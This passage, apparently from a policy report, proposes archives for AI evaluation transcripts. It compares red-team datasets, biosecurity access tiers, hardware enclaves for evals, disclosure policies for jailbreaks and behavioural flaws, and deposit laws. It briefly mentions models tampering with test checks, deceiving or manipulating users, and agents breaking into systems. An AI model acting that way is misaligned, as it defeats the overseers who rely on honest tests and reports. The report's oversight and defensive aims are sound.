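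| Whether a second team can repeat the work | Only with OpenAI's agreement | Only with OpenAI's agreement | Yes, with the same version of the files |

Investigators who visit a company can request more records as they work. The investigators noticed that their transcripts covered too little, asked for more and got them within days. Researchers using the data that Meta deposited at ICPSR can't do this, because they have only what the company handed over. Visitors can also ask employees what a puzzling entry means. Visits can start sooner, too. The investigators were at work eight days after the incident became public, before an archive that takes weeks or months to approve a project would have let them begin.

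The archive does better on the other four points, as long as the developer can't veto readers or drafts. Researchers who don't depend on the developer's goodwill can publish an unwelcome result and still return to the archive. They can also take longer than six days. With more time, the investigators could have read the searches they had to skip.

Developers could combine the two by depositing the files from each investigation when it ends. The deposit would contain the exact transcripts and messages the investigators used, the rule for selecting them, and the instructions given to the AI readers. A second team could then trace another 100 messages, or check whether a different model found the same motives in the agents' reasoning. Transluce's published terms don't include such a deposit.

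The enclave would need unusual equipment because the archive would have to run a capable model on its own computers. Researchers would need AI help to read the transcripts but could not send confidential material to an outside service. Somebody would also have to pay for the computing, and OpenAI would have little reason to pay again for a team it had not chosen.

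## Red-team data and content that could help someone cause harm

An archive that gave researchers ongoing access to AI transcripts would eventually receive some that it should not let people download freely. Many would be red-team data, which records deliberate attempts to make a model behave harmfully and the model's responses. Archives know how to restrict files, but most of the files they restrict could harm only the people described in them.

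A leaked survey file would likely harm the respondents. Removing names lowers that risk, and releasing only totals lowers it further, which is usually enough for survey researchers because they seldom need information about any single person. Hazardous content in red-team data endangers third parties who never agreed to take part. Removing names does not protect them because they do not appear in the record.

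One page of a transcript may contain everything an attacker wants. A vetted reader can remember it and leave the enclave without taking any file, which output review can't prevent.

An archive of hazardous content therefore has to rely more on vetting applicants. Marcotte and colleagues observe that researchers very rarely leak data on purpose, and many of the controls in their seven tiers guard against carelessness. That priority is sensible for surveys, but this kind of archive also has to plan for the rare applicant who intends to misuse the material.

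### Four decisions about release

Much red-team data contains nothing that dangerous, and some of it is openly available. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues published a large set of attacks on Anthropic's early models with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). In 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, attacked models from eight companies. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of the organisers' report.

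SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks from AI, keeps its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) private (Mueller and Donoughe, *2025 in Review*, 2026). *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes a partly released set of safety tests for AI research assistants.

| Dataset | Contents | Screening | Access | Known reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
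| Anthropic, 2022 | 38,961 attacks by 324 paid crowdworkers, with ratings | A program searched for personal details, and staff checked a sample | Open download | Anthropic trained a model to recognise harmful answers on part of it |
| DEF CON, 2023 | Over 17,000 conversations by 2,244 people on 21 topics | No labels showing which company's model answered | Planned for researchers first, later on GitHub | The organisers suggest using it to compare refusals and toxicity |
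| HPCT, July 2026 release | 100 questions on practical work with human pathogens | Questions stay private, and SecureBio removes hazardous details from its reports | Through SecureBio, under contract | A developer's technical report and a study of novices |
| Research assistants, 2025 | Web text, items from older safety datasets, and AI-written items | The team left out personal information where feasible and redacted extreme items | Labelled test items open, riskier parts gated or withheld | None found |

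Ganguli and colleagues published their reasons for and against releasing their red-team data. The data could help others build safety filters and study how attacks work, and few could afford to collect them. The crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. But someone could also use the data to train a harmful model or find weaknesses in systems already in use, and Anthropic worried about bad publicity.

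The team consulted academics and representatives of three companies, who generally favoured release. It still regretted deciding "in a vacuum" and wanted a neutral forum for such questions. The decision to release the data seems reasonable for 2022, when the harmful outputs ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical advice. But the search for personal details looked for things like addresses and card numbers and would not have found dangerous instructions, so a developer with a much more capable model could not rely on the same check.

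Leaving company names out of the DEF CON data protected the companies, much as removing names protects survey respondents, but it also made the results harder to interpret. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete services with extra safety filters. A researcher who finds a harmful answer in the data can't tell which kind of system produced it.

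According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, the organisers planned to release the conversations to researchers in September 2023 and to the public in August 2024. Such a delay gives companies time to fix weaknesses before everyone can read about them. The organisers' report calls the dataset "semi-public", although it directs readers to GitHub, a website for sharing code and data.

SecureBio keeps tighter control. It withholds some tasks from everyone outside the organisation and checks for contamination by comparing models' scores on these tasks with their scores on the rest. Companies receive overall scores but no solutions, and SecureBio forbids them to train on any part of its tests.

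Other people can still use HPCT. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a model's results on all 100 questions and the date of the HPCT release, 9 July 2026, so readers can tell which version the developer used without seeing any questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied how much AI helps novices with biology tasks. Its participants saw questions from HPCT and agreed not to share them.

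Outsiders can't judge whether the test questions measure danger well. Mueller and Donoughe themselves call it an open question how benchmark results translate into real-world risk. Secrecy makes this harder to settle, because few independent biologists can examine the test.

The 2025 set for research assistants has different access rules for different material. The team released test items with their sources and labels for the type and severity of risk. It required an agreement for access to reusable attack templates and raw web pages, or withheld them if the risk outweighed the benefit.

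MHJ, a dataset of attacks by human testers, instead includes the testers' side of each conversation and leaves out the models' answers. According to a review in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), it contains 2,912 prompts from 537 conversations, with the testers' comments and labels for their tactics. The team also removed anything subject to export controls. Researchers can study how people attack a model, but they can't check for themselves whether an attack succeeded. The prompts may also work on other models, so releasing them still carries some risk.

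Some organisations send the whole file to approved applicants. *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora* is an application form for collections of scientific papers used to test whether a model can be made to forget dangerous knowledge. Applicants name their institutions and every collaborator, and promise not to share the data without permission. They are asked to email if the data has not arrived within 24 hours, whereas ICPSR takes weeks to approve access to restricted data. Quick approval may be adequate for a collection of papers, but after sending the file, the provider relies on the applicant's promise not to share it.

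### Biosecurity data levels

These teams each made their own judgement about danger. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common scale for biological data that developers might use to train AI models. The paper notes that two models did worse on virus-related tasks after their developers left out certain viral data, so controlling such data might limit what later models can do.

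Their scale has five levels, and each adds controls to those below it:

| Biosecurity data level | What a model might learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of special concern, which is true of the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs of each user's activity |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species or avoid detection | Users with a verified identity |
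| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease and resist treatment | Approved uses, in a secure environment |
| 4 | What makes new variants of potentially pandemic human viruses more dangerous than known ones | Users who have also passed screening beforehand |

*Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with proposal co-author Jassi Pannu, estimates that about 1% of biological data would face restrictions. The rules would cover only newly created data.

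Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write detailed rules. Each project's lead researcher would classify its data before collecting any, and a local or regional committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would review the most worrying projects itself. Researchers could appeal to an independent body.

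This arrangement responds to problems with existing committees. Some committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) take months to decide who may use genetic data, and scientists have complained that decisions seem arbitrary and are hard to appeal. Many American biosafety rules also apply only to recipients of government grants, while the new rules would apply to companies too.

Cost is a serious objection to secure environments, partly because researchers who train AI models would need a lot of computing power inside them. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress fund a shared platform and that user fees help pay to run it.

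In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an academic at the University of Virginia raises an incentive problem that public money would not solve. Promotion committees have only recently begun to value open software, and most would give little credit for a tool that few people are allowed to use. The academic was discussing a related proposal to restrict biological AI tools, but a scientist who puts data in an enclave could face the same problem.

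Restrictions could also slow the response to an outbreak. The proposal would lift them for pathogens causing a significant outbreak, but somebody would have to recognise the outbreak first. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), the same academic points out that scientists shared the virus's first genome on 10 January 2020, two months before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Vaccine developers were already using the early data when the declaration came. A committee that waited for certainty would have acted too late, so the exception would need to take effect automatically or within days.

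Enforcement may be harder still. One country's rules can't stop a laboratory elsewhere from publishing the same kind of data, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that all the leading countries in biology would need similar rules. Some of the technical protections are also immature. For example, hidden marks that identify who leaked a dataset may not survive editing. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes that the debate in the United States comes as the Trump administration is pushing to develop AI quickly.

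The scale is also uncertain. Jaime Yassif of NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says nobody has resolved how broad such restrictions must be to work. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that data from laboratory tests of a virus are more useful for dangerous purposes than its genetic sequence alone. They add that some models predict viral traits from sequences alone, and that the levels would need to be revised if such models worked well enough.

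An archive of AI evaluations couldn't simply adopt the levels, because they depend on what a model could learn from training on the data. A transcript is dangerous because of what a person could learn from reading it. One page of clear advice would add almost nothing to a model's training, while a table of a million measurements might help train a model but be useless to a human reader. The procedure, with its neutral panel, deadlines and appeals, would transfer better. It is close to the forum that Ganguli and colleagues wanted in 2022.

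### How to audit a record without reading it

An auditor often wants to know whether a published score is right, and may be able to find out without reading any dangerous text.

One method is to send code to the data, as in the batch tier that Marcotte and colleagues propose. Some secure research platforms keep a public log of every job run on the real data, so outsiders can at least see what others have examined. With AI transcripts, staff would have to check the results for hazardous text as well as personal details, because a program could copy passages into its output. The auditor still wouldn't know whether the transcripts were complete, or whether they contained problems that the program was not written to find.

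Redacted copies let the auditor see the form of a test. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends that developers publish one example question from each biological benchmark, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed. A reader can then see whether the question tests factual knowledge or practical judgement. But one question is weak evidence about the rest of the benchmark, especially if the developer chose it. The reader also can't tell whether a detail was removed because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. SecureBio's rules address this second problem by not allowing developers to redact results to conceal performance. SecureBio also states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

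If every transcript has labels for its subject, its severity and whether the model refused, an auditor can calculate, without reading the transcripts, how often the model refused the most serious requests. That rate is only as accurate as the labels. In Anthropic's 2022 data, for example, attackers rated their own success and a separate model scored how harmless the answers were. The two measures agreed on average but often differed for individual attacks.

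A vetted expert could check the labels by reading a small random sample, which would limit how much hazardous text the expert saw. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 60 transcripts has about a 95% chance of including at least one mistake, since 0.95⁶⁰ is roughly 0.05. But a sample that size would probably miss very rare mistakes. If only one label in 1,000 is wrong, it has about a 94% chance of including no mistakes.

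The most ambitious method replaces the locked room or remote desktop with an enclave built into computer hardware. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) tested one with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The evaluator wanted to hide its questions from Google, and Google wanted to hide the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, from the evaluator.

The enclave runs on chips that encrypt their memory, so even the company that owns the computers should not be able to read it. Before uploading anything, both parties receive a signed fingerprint of the software inside and check that it matches the software they expected. They then upload the model and the questions, and each approves the other's code. If part of the code is secret, a checking program can confirm that the secret part uses only approved commands, none of which can send data out. The enclave runs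 the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

The questions came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before. Staff at AVERI, a research institute for AI verification, decrypted the answers and judged them. This let the institute test a commercial model without showing its developer the questions. According to Trask and colleagues, the hardware adds less than 5% to the computing, and the main bottleneck is agreeing on contracts and reviewing code.

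But the pilot did not fully meet its own design, and an evaluator would still have had to trust Google in several places. Google's code relied on proprietary components that the team could not replace in time, so outsiders could not inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. The team told AVERI, which accepted the risk. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what software was running, and outsiders could not rebuild part of the operating system to confirm that it matched the published source. Google also owned the model and supplied the cloud computers.

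This kind of enclave also hides the questions from the developer, but it doesn't make them safe for the evaluator. AVERI's staff had to read the answers to judge them. The technique would be most useful to an archive for re-scoring old transcripts with an automatic grader. The grader's author could keep the grader secret from the developer, and nobody would need to read the transcripts.

Under a related proposal in *Attestable Audits* (2025), the hardware would sign each result and a public registry would list it. Anyone could then check that a particular test had produced a particular score on a particular model. The signature would not show that the test was good, or that the score reflected the model's full ability. Like a checksum, it also could not reveal whether someone had altered old transcripts before the result was signed.

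Evaluators can improve their methods without any of these records. A working group announced by NTI (2026) will study whether biological tests measure what they are supposed to and give consistent scores, but its members will not exchange questions or evaluation data. They may agree on how to check a test without checking any of the existing ones.

### Security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws

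An auditor who finds a weakness in a model has to decide whom to tell and when. Transluce's disclosure policy treats security vulnerabilities differently from behavioural flaws.

A security vulnerability must be reproducible and clearly undesirable. It must also be able to give malicious people real help in the near term, and have a specific fix that the developer could feasibly make. Most are ordinary software flaws, but Transluce includes the most severe weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past the safeguards on many subjects.

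Transluce tells the public about vulnerabilities of this kind within 60 days of telling the developer, but it can agree to wait longer if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix them. It may also warn other developers whose models could have the same weakness.

Behavioural flaws include flattery, deception, manipulation and a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Transluce sets no deadline for these and decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the notice period, and whether secrecy would protect the public. Reporting that a chatbot manipulates its users may help people choose a safer product while giving attackers little they can use.

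The distinction is sensible because a developer can often repair a filter in weeks, while nobody knows how to remove deception from a model by a set deadline. It works less well for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't repair the copies people already have. Even a very dangerous weakness may then fail the requirement that a fix be feasible. Transluce covers such cases with an exception that lets it withhold information likely to cause more harm than good.

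Transluce may also withhold some of the prompts that revealed a weakness. A developer who had every prompt could block only those prompts without fixing the underlying problem. Transluce can use the withheld prompts to test whether the fix works more generally. An archive could store them separately and release them after the test.

### When a hazard expires

A transcript can contain a jailbreak, a private test question and a dangerous answer. The reasons for restricting them will stop applying at different times, so an archive should be able to release one part while keeping the others closed.

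A jailbreak becomes less sensitive once the developer has fixed the weakness and someone has confirmed the fix. The archive should also check whether the same technique works on other models, particularly ones their developers can't update.

A test question needs protection from contamination for as long as evaluators use the test, which may not be long. Cai's *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* shows scores rising on all the biology tests in SecureBio's chart. SecureBio reports that leading models now do better than its human experts, and its public dashboard can show when a test has become too easy to distinguish between models. Retired questions can still be hazardous, so when evaluators retire a test, they should review its questions rather than release them automatically.

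A dangerous answer does not become safe just because time has passed. It may matter less if the same information is easy to find, or if a new treatment or safeguard makes the attack much less harmful. Withholding an old transcript achieves little if every public model now gives the same answer. But a vague answer that was useless to a novice in 2022 may become useful in 2026, when a better model can fill in the missing steps.

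ICPSR's delayed release, with a date fixed at deposit, would therefore suit test questions better than dangerous answers. The archive could record why it restricted the answers, what change might justify releasing them, and when an independent panel will review the restriction. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise want their Board to revisit the data levels regularly.

The panel should be able to tighten access as well as relax it, but tightening works only while the archive controls the copies. Nobody could now withdraw the conversations that Anthropic published in 2022, for example. An archive that is unsure about a transcript could release the labels first, then a redacted copy, and the full text only after a further review, and it could stop after any of these steps.

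## Rules that require data to be deposited, kept or shown

An archive can restrict, review and release only what someone has given it, and few people hand over their data unprompted. Social science archives fill up partly because funders and journals make deposit a condition of funding or publication. The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York require developers to document some of their evaluations, but none requires them to deposit the data in an archive.

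### The ESRC's deposit rule

The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), which funds the UK Data Service, has required its grant holders to deposit their data since the 1990s. Under its policy (ESRC, 2021), applicants submit a plan that lists the data they expect to produce, any difficulty they foresee in sharing them, and what they will do about it. Anyone who thinks sharing will be impossible has to explain why when they apply.

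The researcher must deposit all the data from the project with the UK Data Service or another suitable repository within three months of the end of the grant. Data that support a published article are due when the article appears. Researchers who want to publish first can embargo their data, generally for no more than twelve months after the grant ends, but the embargo must not delay a public description of the data.

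Exemptions are narrow, and researchers qualify only if they considered consent for sharing, anonymisation and restricted access before starting work. Failing to ask participants for consent to share isn't a valid reason unless an ethics review deliberately approved the omission. Sensitivity alone is seldom a valid reason either, because data that remain identifiable after anonymisation may still be suitable for an enclave.

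The ESRC can withhold the final payment of a grant if the data are late or below standard. UKRI, which oversees the ESRC and the other British research councils, says in *Publishing your research findings* that researchers also cannot apply for new funding until they have deposited their data and told the UK Data Service where to find them. This is probably the more serious penalty for academics who depend on one grant after another.

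Even so, many grant holders may not comply. Aragon, Antonioletti and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the software and data used in the social sciences*, surveyed British social scientists for the ESRC. Only 34% of those with ESRC funding in the previous five years reported sharing their data. The survey had 164 responses, fewer than the 380 needed for a representative sample, and some respondents' grants may still have been running. The true rate could be well above 34%, but the estimate would have to be far off for every grant holder to be complying.

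Other funders have had similar trouble. Couture reports in *To move towards a more open science, we must free the data* that little more than a quarter of the research projects in one study met their funder's conditions on sharing data. She blames the lack of professional reward for sharing and recommends that funders set up dedicated archives.

Journals may do better than funders at getting researchers to deposit data. In a survey of life scientists described in *Codifying Collegiality*, 90% said they always deposited data in an outside repository when a journal required it. People tend to overstate their compliance in such surveys, but the difference is plausible because a journal can refuse to publish until the data arrive, while a funder that withholds the last payment has already paid the rest.

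Allanson, Daly and colleagues (2025), in *ESRC Research Data Policy in a Changing Landscape*, reviewed the policy at the ESRC's request. Researchers and data managers generally liked having deposit as the default, but felt strongly that grants did not cover the work of preparing data. The review also recommended that researchers' plans address the "risk of harm" from sharing, so that riskier data could have tighter restrictions. An AI archive would need to match restrictions to risk from the start.

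In October 2026 UKRI published a new single data policy for all its research councils. It will apply to funding opportunities from 1 April 2027 and has an annex on depositing social science data. UKRI has not yet explained how it will monitor compliance but promises to do so before the policy starts.

The ESRC policy does not specify how long data must be kept, as the Digital Curation Centre points out. The draft of the new policy (UKRI, 2025) proposed that the data behind published findings stay accessible for at least ten years after publication or last known reuse, whichever was later. Researchers could delete data after a proper assessment, but the description would have to remain, ideally with a note of what had happened to the data. Such a rule would require tombstone pages like the one GESIS uses.

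### Promises to share on request

Many journals accept a weaker commitment, a statement in the article that the data are available on reasonable request. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) tested whether authors kept this commitment in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*. They found 1,792 articles published by BioMed Central in January 2019 whose authors said they were willing to share their data, and wrote to those authors to ask for the data.

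According to *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research*, 93.1% of the authors asked for data declined or did not answer, and only 123 supplied data in a usable form.

The study covers one publisher and one month, and it is hard to know why some authors didn't reply. Some emails will have gone to abandoned addresses, and some authors may not have thought a request from strangers reasonable. But the articles were at most three years old, so the gradual loss of old files that Vines and colleagues measured can explain little of the result.

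Requiring authors to write such a statement may not help either. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* compared 65 surgical trials published before an international group of medical editors introduced a policy on data sharing statements with 65 published afterwards. Eleven of the later trials had detailed statements, compared with none of the earlier ones. Five of the 11 statements offered data on request, but the researchers reached nobody when they followed the instructions. They obtained data from two trials in each group.

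With so few successes, the comparison could miss a small improvement. It still suggests that a rule about what people declare can change what they declare without much changing access to the data. The AI laws rely heavily on declarations.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act has the most detailed requirements of the three. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks, to document how it tested the model and the results. The provider must give this documentation to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, on request. Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most capable models, including evaluations and documented attempts to make the model misbehave.

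The Act does not specify how much of each run the provider has to record. A code of practice from July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply, gives some of the missing detail. Signatories whose models could pose the most serious risks send the AI Office a report on each model. For every relevant evaluation, the report describes how the developer ran and scored the test, and includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The AI Office can ask for more. Signatories keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

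Random samples are better than extracts the developer picks, but five is very few. In the earlier example of the 200 faulty programs, the model had tampered with the checks in 30 of the 1,000 transcripts. Five random transcripts would have about a 14% chance of including at least one of the 30. A hundred would have about a 96% chance, but officials who suspected nothing would have little reason to ask for that many.

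Articles 91 and 92 let the Commission demand further information and, in some circumstances, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing the duties on general-purpose models. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, so outside researchers gain no right to read any of this material. The public may get a summary of the report if one is needed to deal with the risk.

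### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another schedule in writing, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and describe the role of any outside evaluators.

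Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years. That text may be only a summary, and a developer could delete all the transcripts behind it without breaking the retention rule.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. A developer could therefore comply by thoroughly describing weak testing.

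New York came close to a stronger rule. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 would have required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to repeat the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years.

The amendment of 27 March 2026 removed it by repealing the relevant article in full. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that Hochul, when signing the bill, complained that it imposed broad duties without being specific enough. She had already agreed changes with the legislature. The new version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* largely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends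 the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* describes the same kind of summaries and the same five-year period for unredacted text.

Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act also included a third-party audit, but lawmakers dropped it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, while California allows 15 days.

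The amended act does, however, give a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office might use that power to specify which records of an evaluation a developer should keep.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
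| Evaluation records that must exist | Documentation of tests and results; under the code, at least five random samples per relevant evaluation | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | Much the same summaries |
| How long | At least ten years after the model goes on the market, under the code | Five years for the unredacted text of published documents | Five years for the unredacted text of published documents |
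| Who may see them | The AI Office, and experts the Commission appoints | The public, after redactions; the Office of Emergency Services for summaries on internal use | The public, after redactions |
| Copy of the transcripts for an independent body | None, apart from the samples sent to the AI Office | None | None |

The penalties for breaking reporting rules matter as well as the duties the rules impose. Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to report their results in a federal database. According to *Breaking the silence*, many sponsors ignored the requirement and officials did little to enforce it. California can fine an AI developer up to $1 million per violation. Its law classes a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum fine per violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

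### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, already forces online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to open their data to outsiders. Meta could decide whether the 2020 election studies took place, but under Article 40 of the Act a regulator decides whether such studies take place.

A researcher applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. Ireland's coordinator makes the final decision on many requests because several of the largest platforms have their European headquarters there. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and show that they can keep the data secure. The research must concern risks to society in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, or platforms' measures against those risks.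 Applicants also promise to publish their results free of charge.

If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to object, and can do so only if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative with its objection, such as other data that would serve the same purpose, and the coordinator then decides.

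This procedure would suit AI evaluations well. A developer could say that a transcript contained a secret, and an official would weigh that claim against the value of the research. At the UK Data Service and ICPSR, by contrast, a data owner can sometimes simply refuse.

The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. They also require platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold, so that people know what they can request. Even a team that applied on the first day would have had little more than a year to pass vetting, obtain the data and finish a study.

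The early results come from a simpler part of Article 40, which entitles qualified researchers to data that are already public on a platform. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access so burdensome that researchers were often left with partial or unreliable data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access. This was its first fine under the Act and came two years after it opened the case.

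Getting data through a legal right to it can therefore take a long time. A similar case against an AI developer might not finish until a year after the model had been taken off the market.

Another weakness of Article 40, from an archive's point of view, is that the platform keeps the data and can still supply an incomplete file by mistake, as Facebook did with Social Science One. A deposit made soon after each evaluation would give the regulator an earlier copy to compare with any file the platform supplies later.

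### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Developers could argue that compulsory deposit of transcripts would reveal how they build their models, and that a competitor might learn from the transcripts even if an archive admitted only academics. Some academics have similar worries about their own data. *Complementary, alternative, and integrative medicine researchers' practices and perceived barriers* reports a survey in which 32% mentioned control of intellectual property as a barrier to sharing, and 37% feared uses they had not intended.

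Funders have dealt with commercially sensitive data by restricting access but still requiring an explanation. UKRI's 2025 draft allowed a commercial partner's data to stay closed where necessary, but called for a public description wherever possible, including the reason for the restriction and what applicants would need to do to gain access. A similar rule for AI companies would protect a training method while still disclosing that the evaluation took place. It would not satisfy a company that wants to keep an unreleased model's existence secret, though a short delay before publishing the description could meet that concern.

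Security is a harder problem, because an archive holding every developer's most dangerous transcripts would attract thieves and foreign governments, and a university might protect them less well than the developer had. For this small part of the material, a mandate could let the developer keep the transcripts while an independent body held their checksums and the list of runs. The developer could not then alter or remove a transcript unnoticed, though it could still delay a researcher who wanted to read one.

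Privacy is the easiest of the three to answer. Evaluators who build a test from emails could invent them, or use real ones and plan for consent and anonymisation, as ESRC grant holders must. Neither precaution helps when a model breaks into a real company's database, so transcripts of such break-ins would still need to be kept in an enclave.

### Would a mandate discourage recording?

The remaining objection is that people who know outsiders will read their records may keep fewer of them. A developer's lawyers could advise staff to shorten logs, delete them sooner or skip a test that might go badly. SB 53 already creates a mild incentive of this kind, because a developer that assesses the risks of internal use less often has fewer summaries to send to the state.

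The ESRC's experience offers little reassurance that AI laboratories would keep their transcripts under a similar mandate. Sociologists who collect no data have no article to publish, so the mandate can't make that option attractive to them, whereas an AI laboratory can delete its transcripts and still publish the score.

Part of the answer is to require developers to keep records as well as deposit them. A harness writes transcripts automatically, so a developer would have to act deliberately to avoid having them, and a rule could forbid that. Developers also need the transcripts for their own use, as Anthropic did when it searched for intrusions by its models.

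A duty to archive every experiment might stop staff from trying things out informally, which is often how people find unexpected behaviour. UKRI's draft concentrated on the data needed to validate published findings and data with lasting value for reuse. An equivalent rule for AI would cover every evaluation that a developer cites in public or to a regulator, including the runs it left out of the score. Other tests might need only an entry in a list. Some developers would be tempted to label an awkward result as informal, but the label would be on record, and a regulator could question it.

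Leniency could also help. The UK Data Service may reduce the penalty for researchers who promptly report their own mistakes, and a regulator could do the same for developers who disclosed a problem before a deposited transcript revealed it.

These rules can't require records of a test that a developer decided not to run, so a regulator would also need the power to run its own tests on the model, as the European Commission can under Article 92 of the AI Act.

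## What carries over: an archive deposit worked through for one evaluation

No law described so far makes a developer hand its transcripts to an independent archive, and no developer appears to have volunteered a full set. To see how such a deposit would work, it helps to invent one. The existing cases supply most of the parts:

| Case | What it records | Who holds it | Who decides access | What an outsider can check |
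|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurobarometer at GESIS | Survey answers, questionnaires, codebooks | GESIS | GESIS, on terms agreed with the depositor | Published tables, and whether a copy contains known errors |
| SecureLab | Detailed records about people | UK Data Service | The data owner, after the Service's checks | Published results, if the owner approves the project |
| 2020 election study | What people saw on Facebook and Instagram, and their survey answers | ICPSR | ICPSR | The published papers, but not what Meta left out |
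| Every Eval Ever | Scores and settings, sometimes item-level data | Hugging Face, for the EvalEval Coalition | Open to all | Whether two scores used the same settings, if the records include them |
| OpenEval | Test items, answers and scores | The project | Open to all | Any single score |
| Anthropic's search | 481 million transcripts | Anthropic | Anthropic | One complete transcript |
| Hugging Face attack | About 1,300 transcripts, and the agents' messages | OpenAI | OpenAI | The investigators' report and 30 quoted passages |
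| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 questions and models' answers | SecureBio | SecureBio | A score and the release date |

The three archives hold data that others produced and can admit readers the producers didn't choose, though some owners can still refuse access. The two open repositories also hold other people's results, but most of those were already public. The companies still hold the transcripts that matter most for safety and decide who reads them.

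Completeness is a weak point nearly everywhere. The investigators at OpenAI could check their transcripts for gaps only because they had a second record, the more than 70,000 messages and files that METR says the agents posted on their board.

### An invented evaluation with 141,000 transcripts

Suppose a developer tests three models on 471 exercises in breaking into computer systems, with 100 attempts by each model at each exercise. This fictional evaluation is about as large as the set that Anthropic searched in July 2026. The test server fails throughout one exercise, so the developer has 141,000 transcripts instead of the planned 141,300.

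Anyone could read the catalogue record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A DOI for version 1.0.0, with a list of known errors |
| Evaluator | The developer, with an outside company that built 68 of the exercises |
| Models | Exact versions, with a code name for one unreleased model until its launch |
| Runs planned | 471 exercises × 3 models × 100 attempts = 141,300 |
| Transcripts deposited | 141,000, with the missing 300 all from the exercise whose server failed |
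| Internet access | Intended: none. Tested: the date and result of each check |
| Integrity | A checksum for each transcript, which the harness sent to the archive when the run ended |
| Access | Conditions for each group of files, and the date of the next review |
| Decisions | The members of the independent panel, and its reasons for each refusal |

The files themselves would have four sets of conditions, based on the tiers that Marcotte and colleagues propose:

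| Access | Files | Transcripts | Nearest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | One row per run, with a code for the exercise, the model, the result and any error | None | 0 Unrestricted |
| Registered users | Commands and their results from 400 exercises with published solutions | 120,000 | 1 Registered |
| Enclave | Complete transcripts from 68 private exercises, and the models' reasoning from the other 400 | 20,400 | 4 Remote |
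| Submitted code only | Transcripts from two exercises in which models found unrepaired flaws in widely used software | 600 | 6 Batch |

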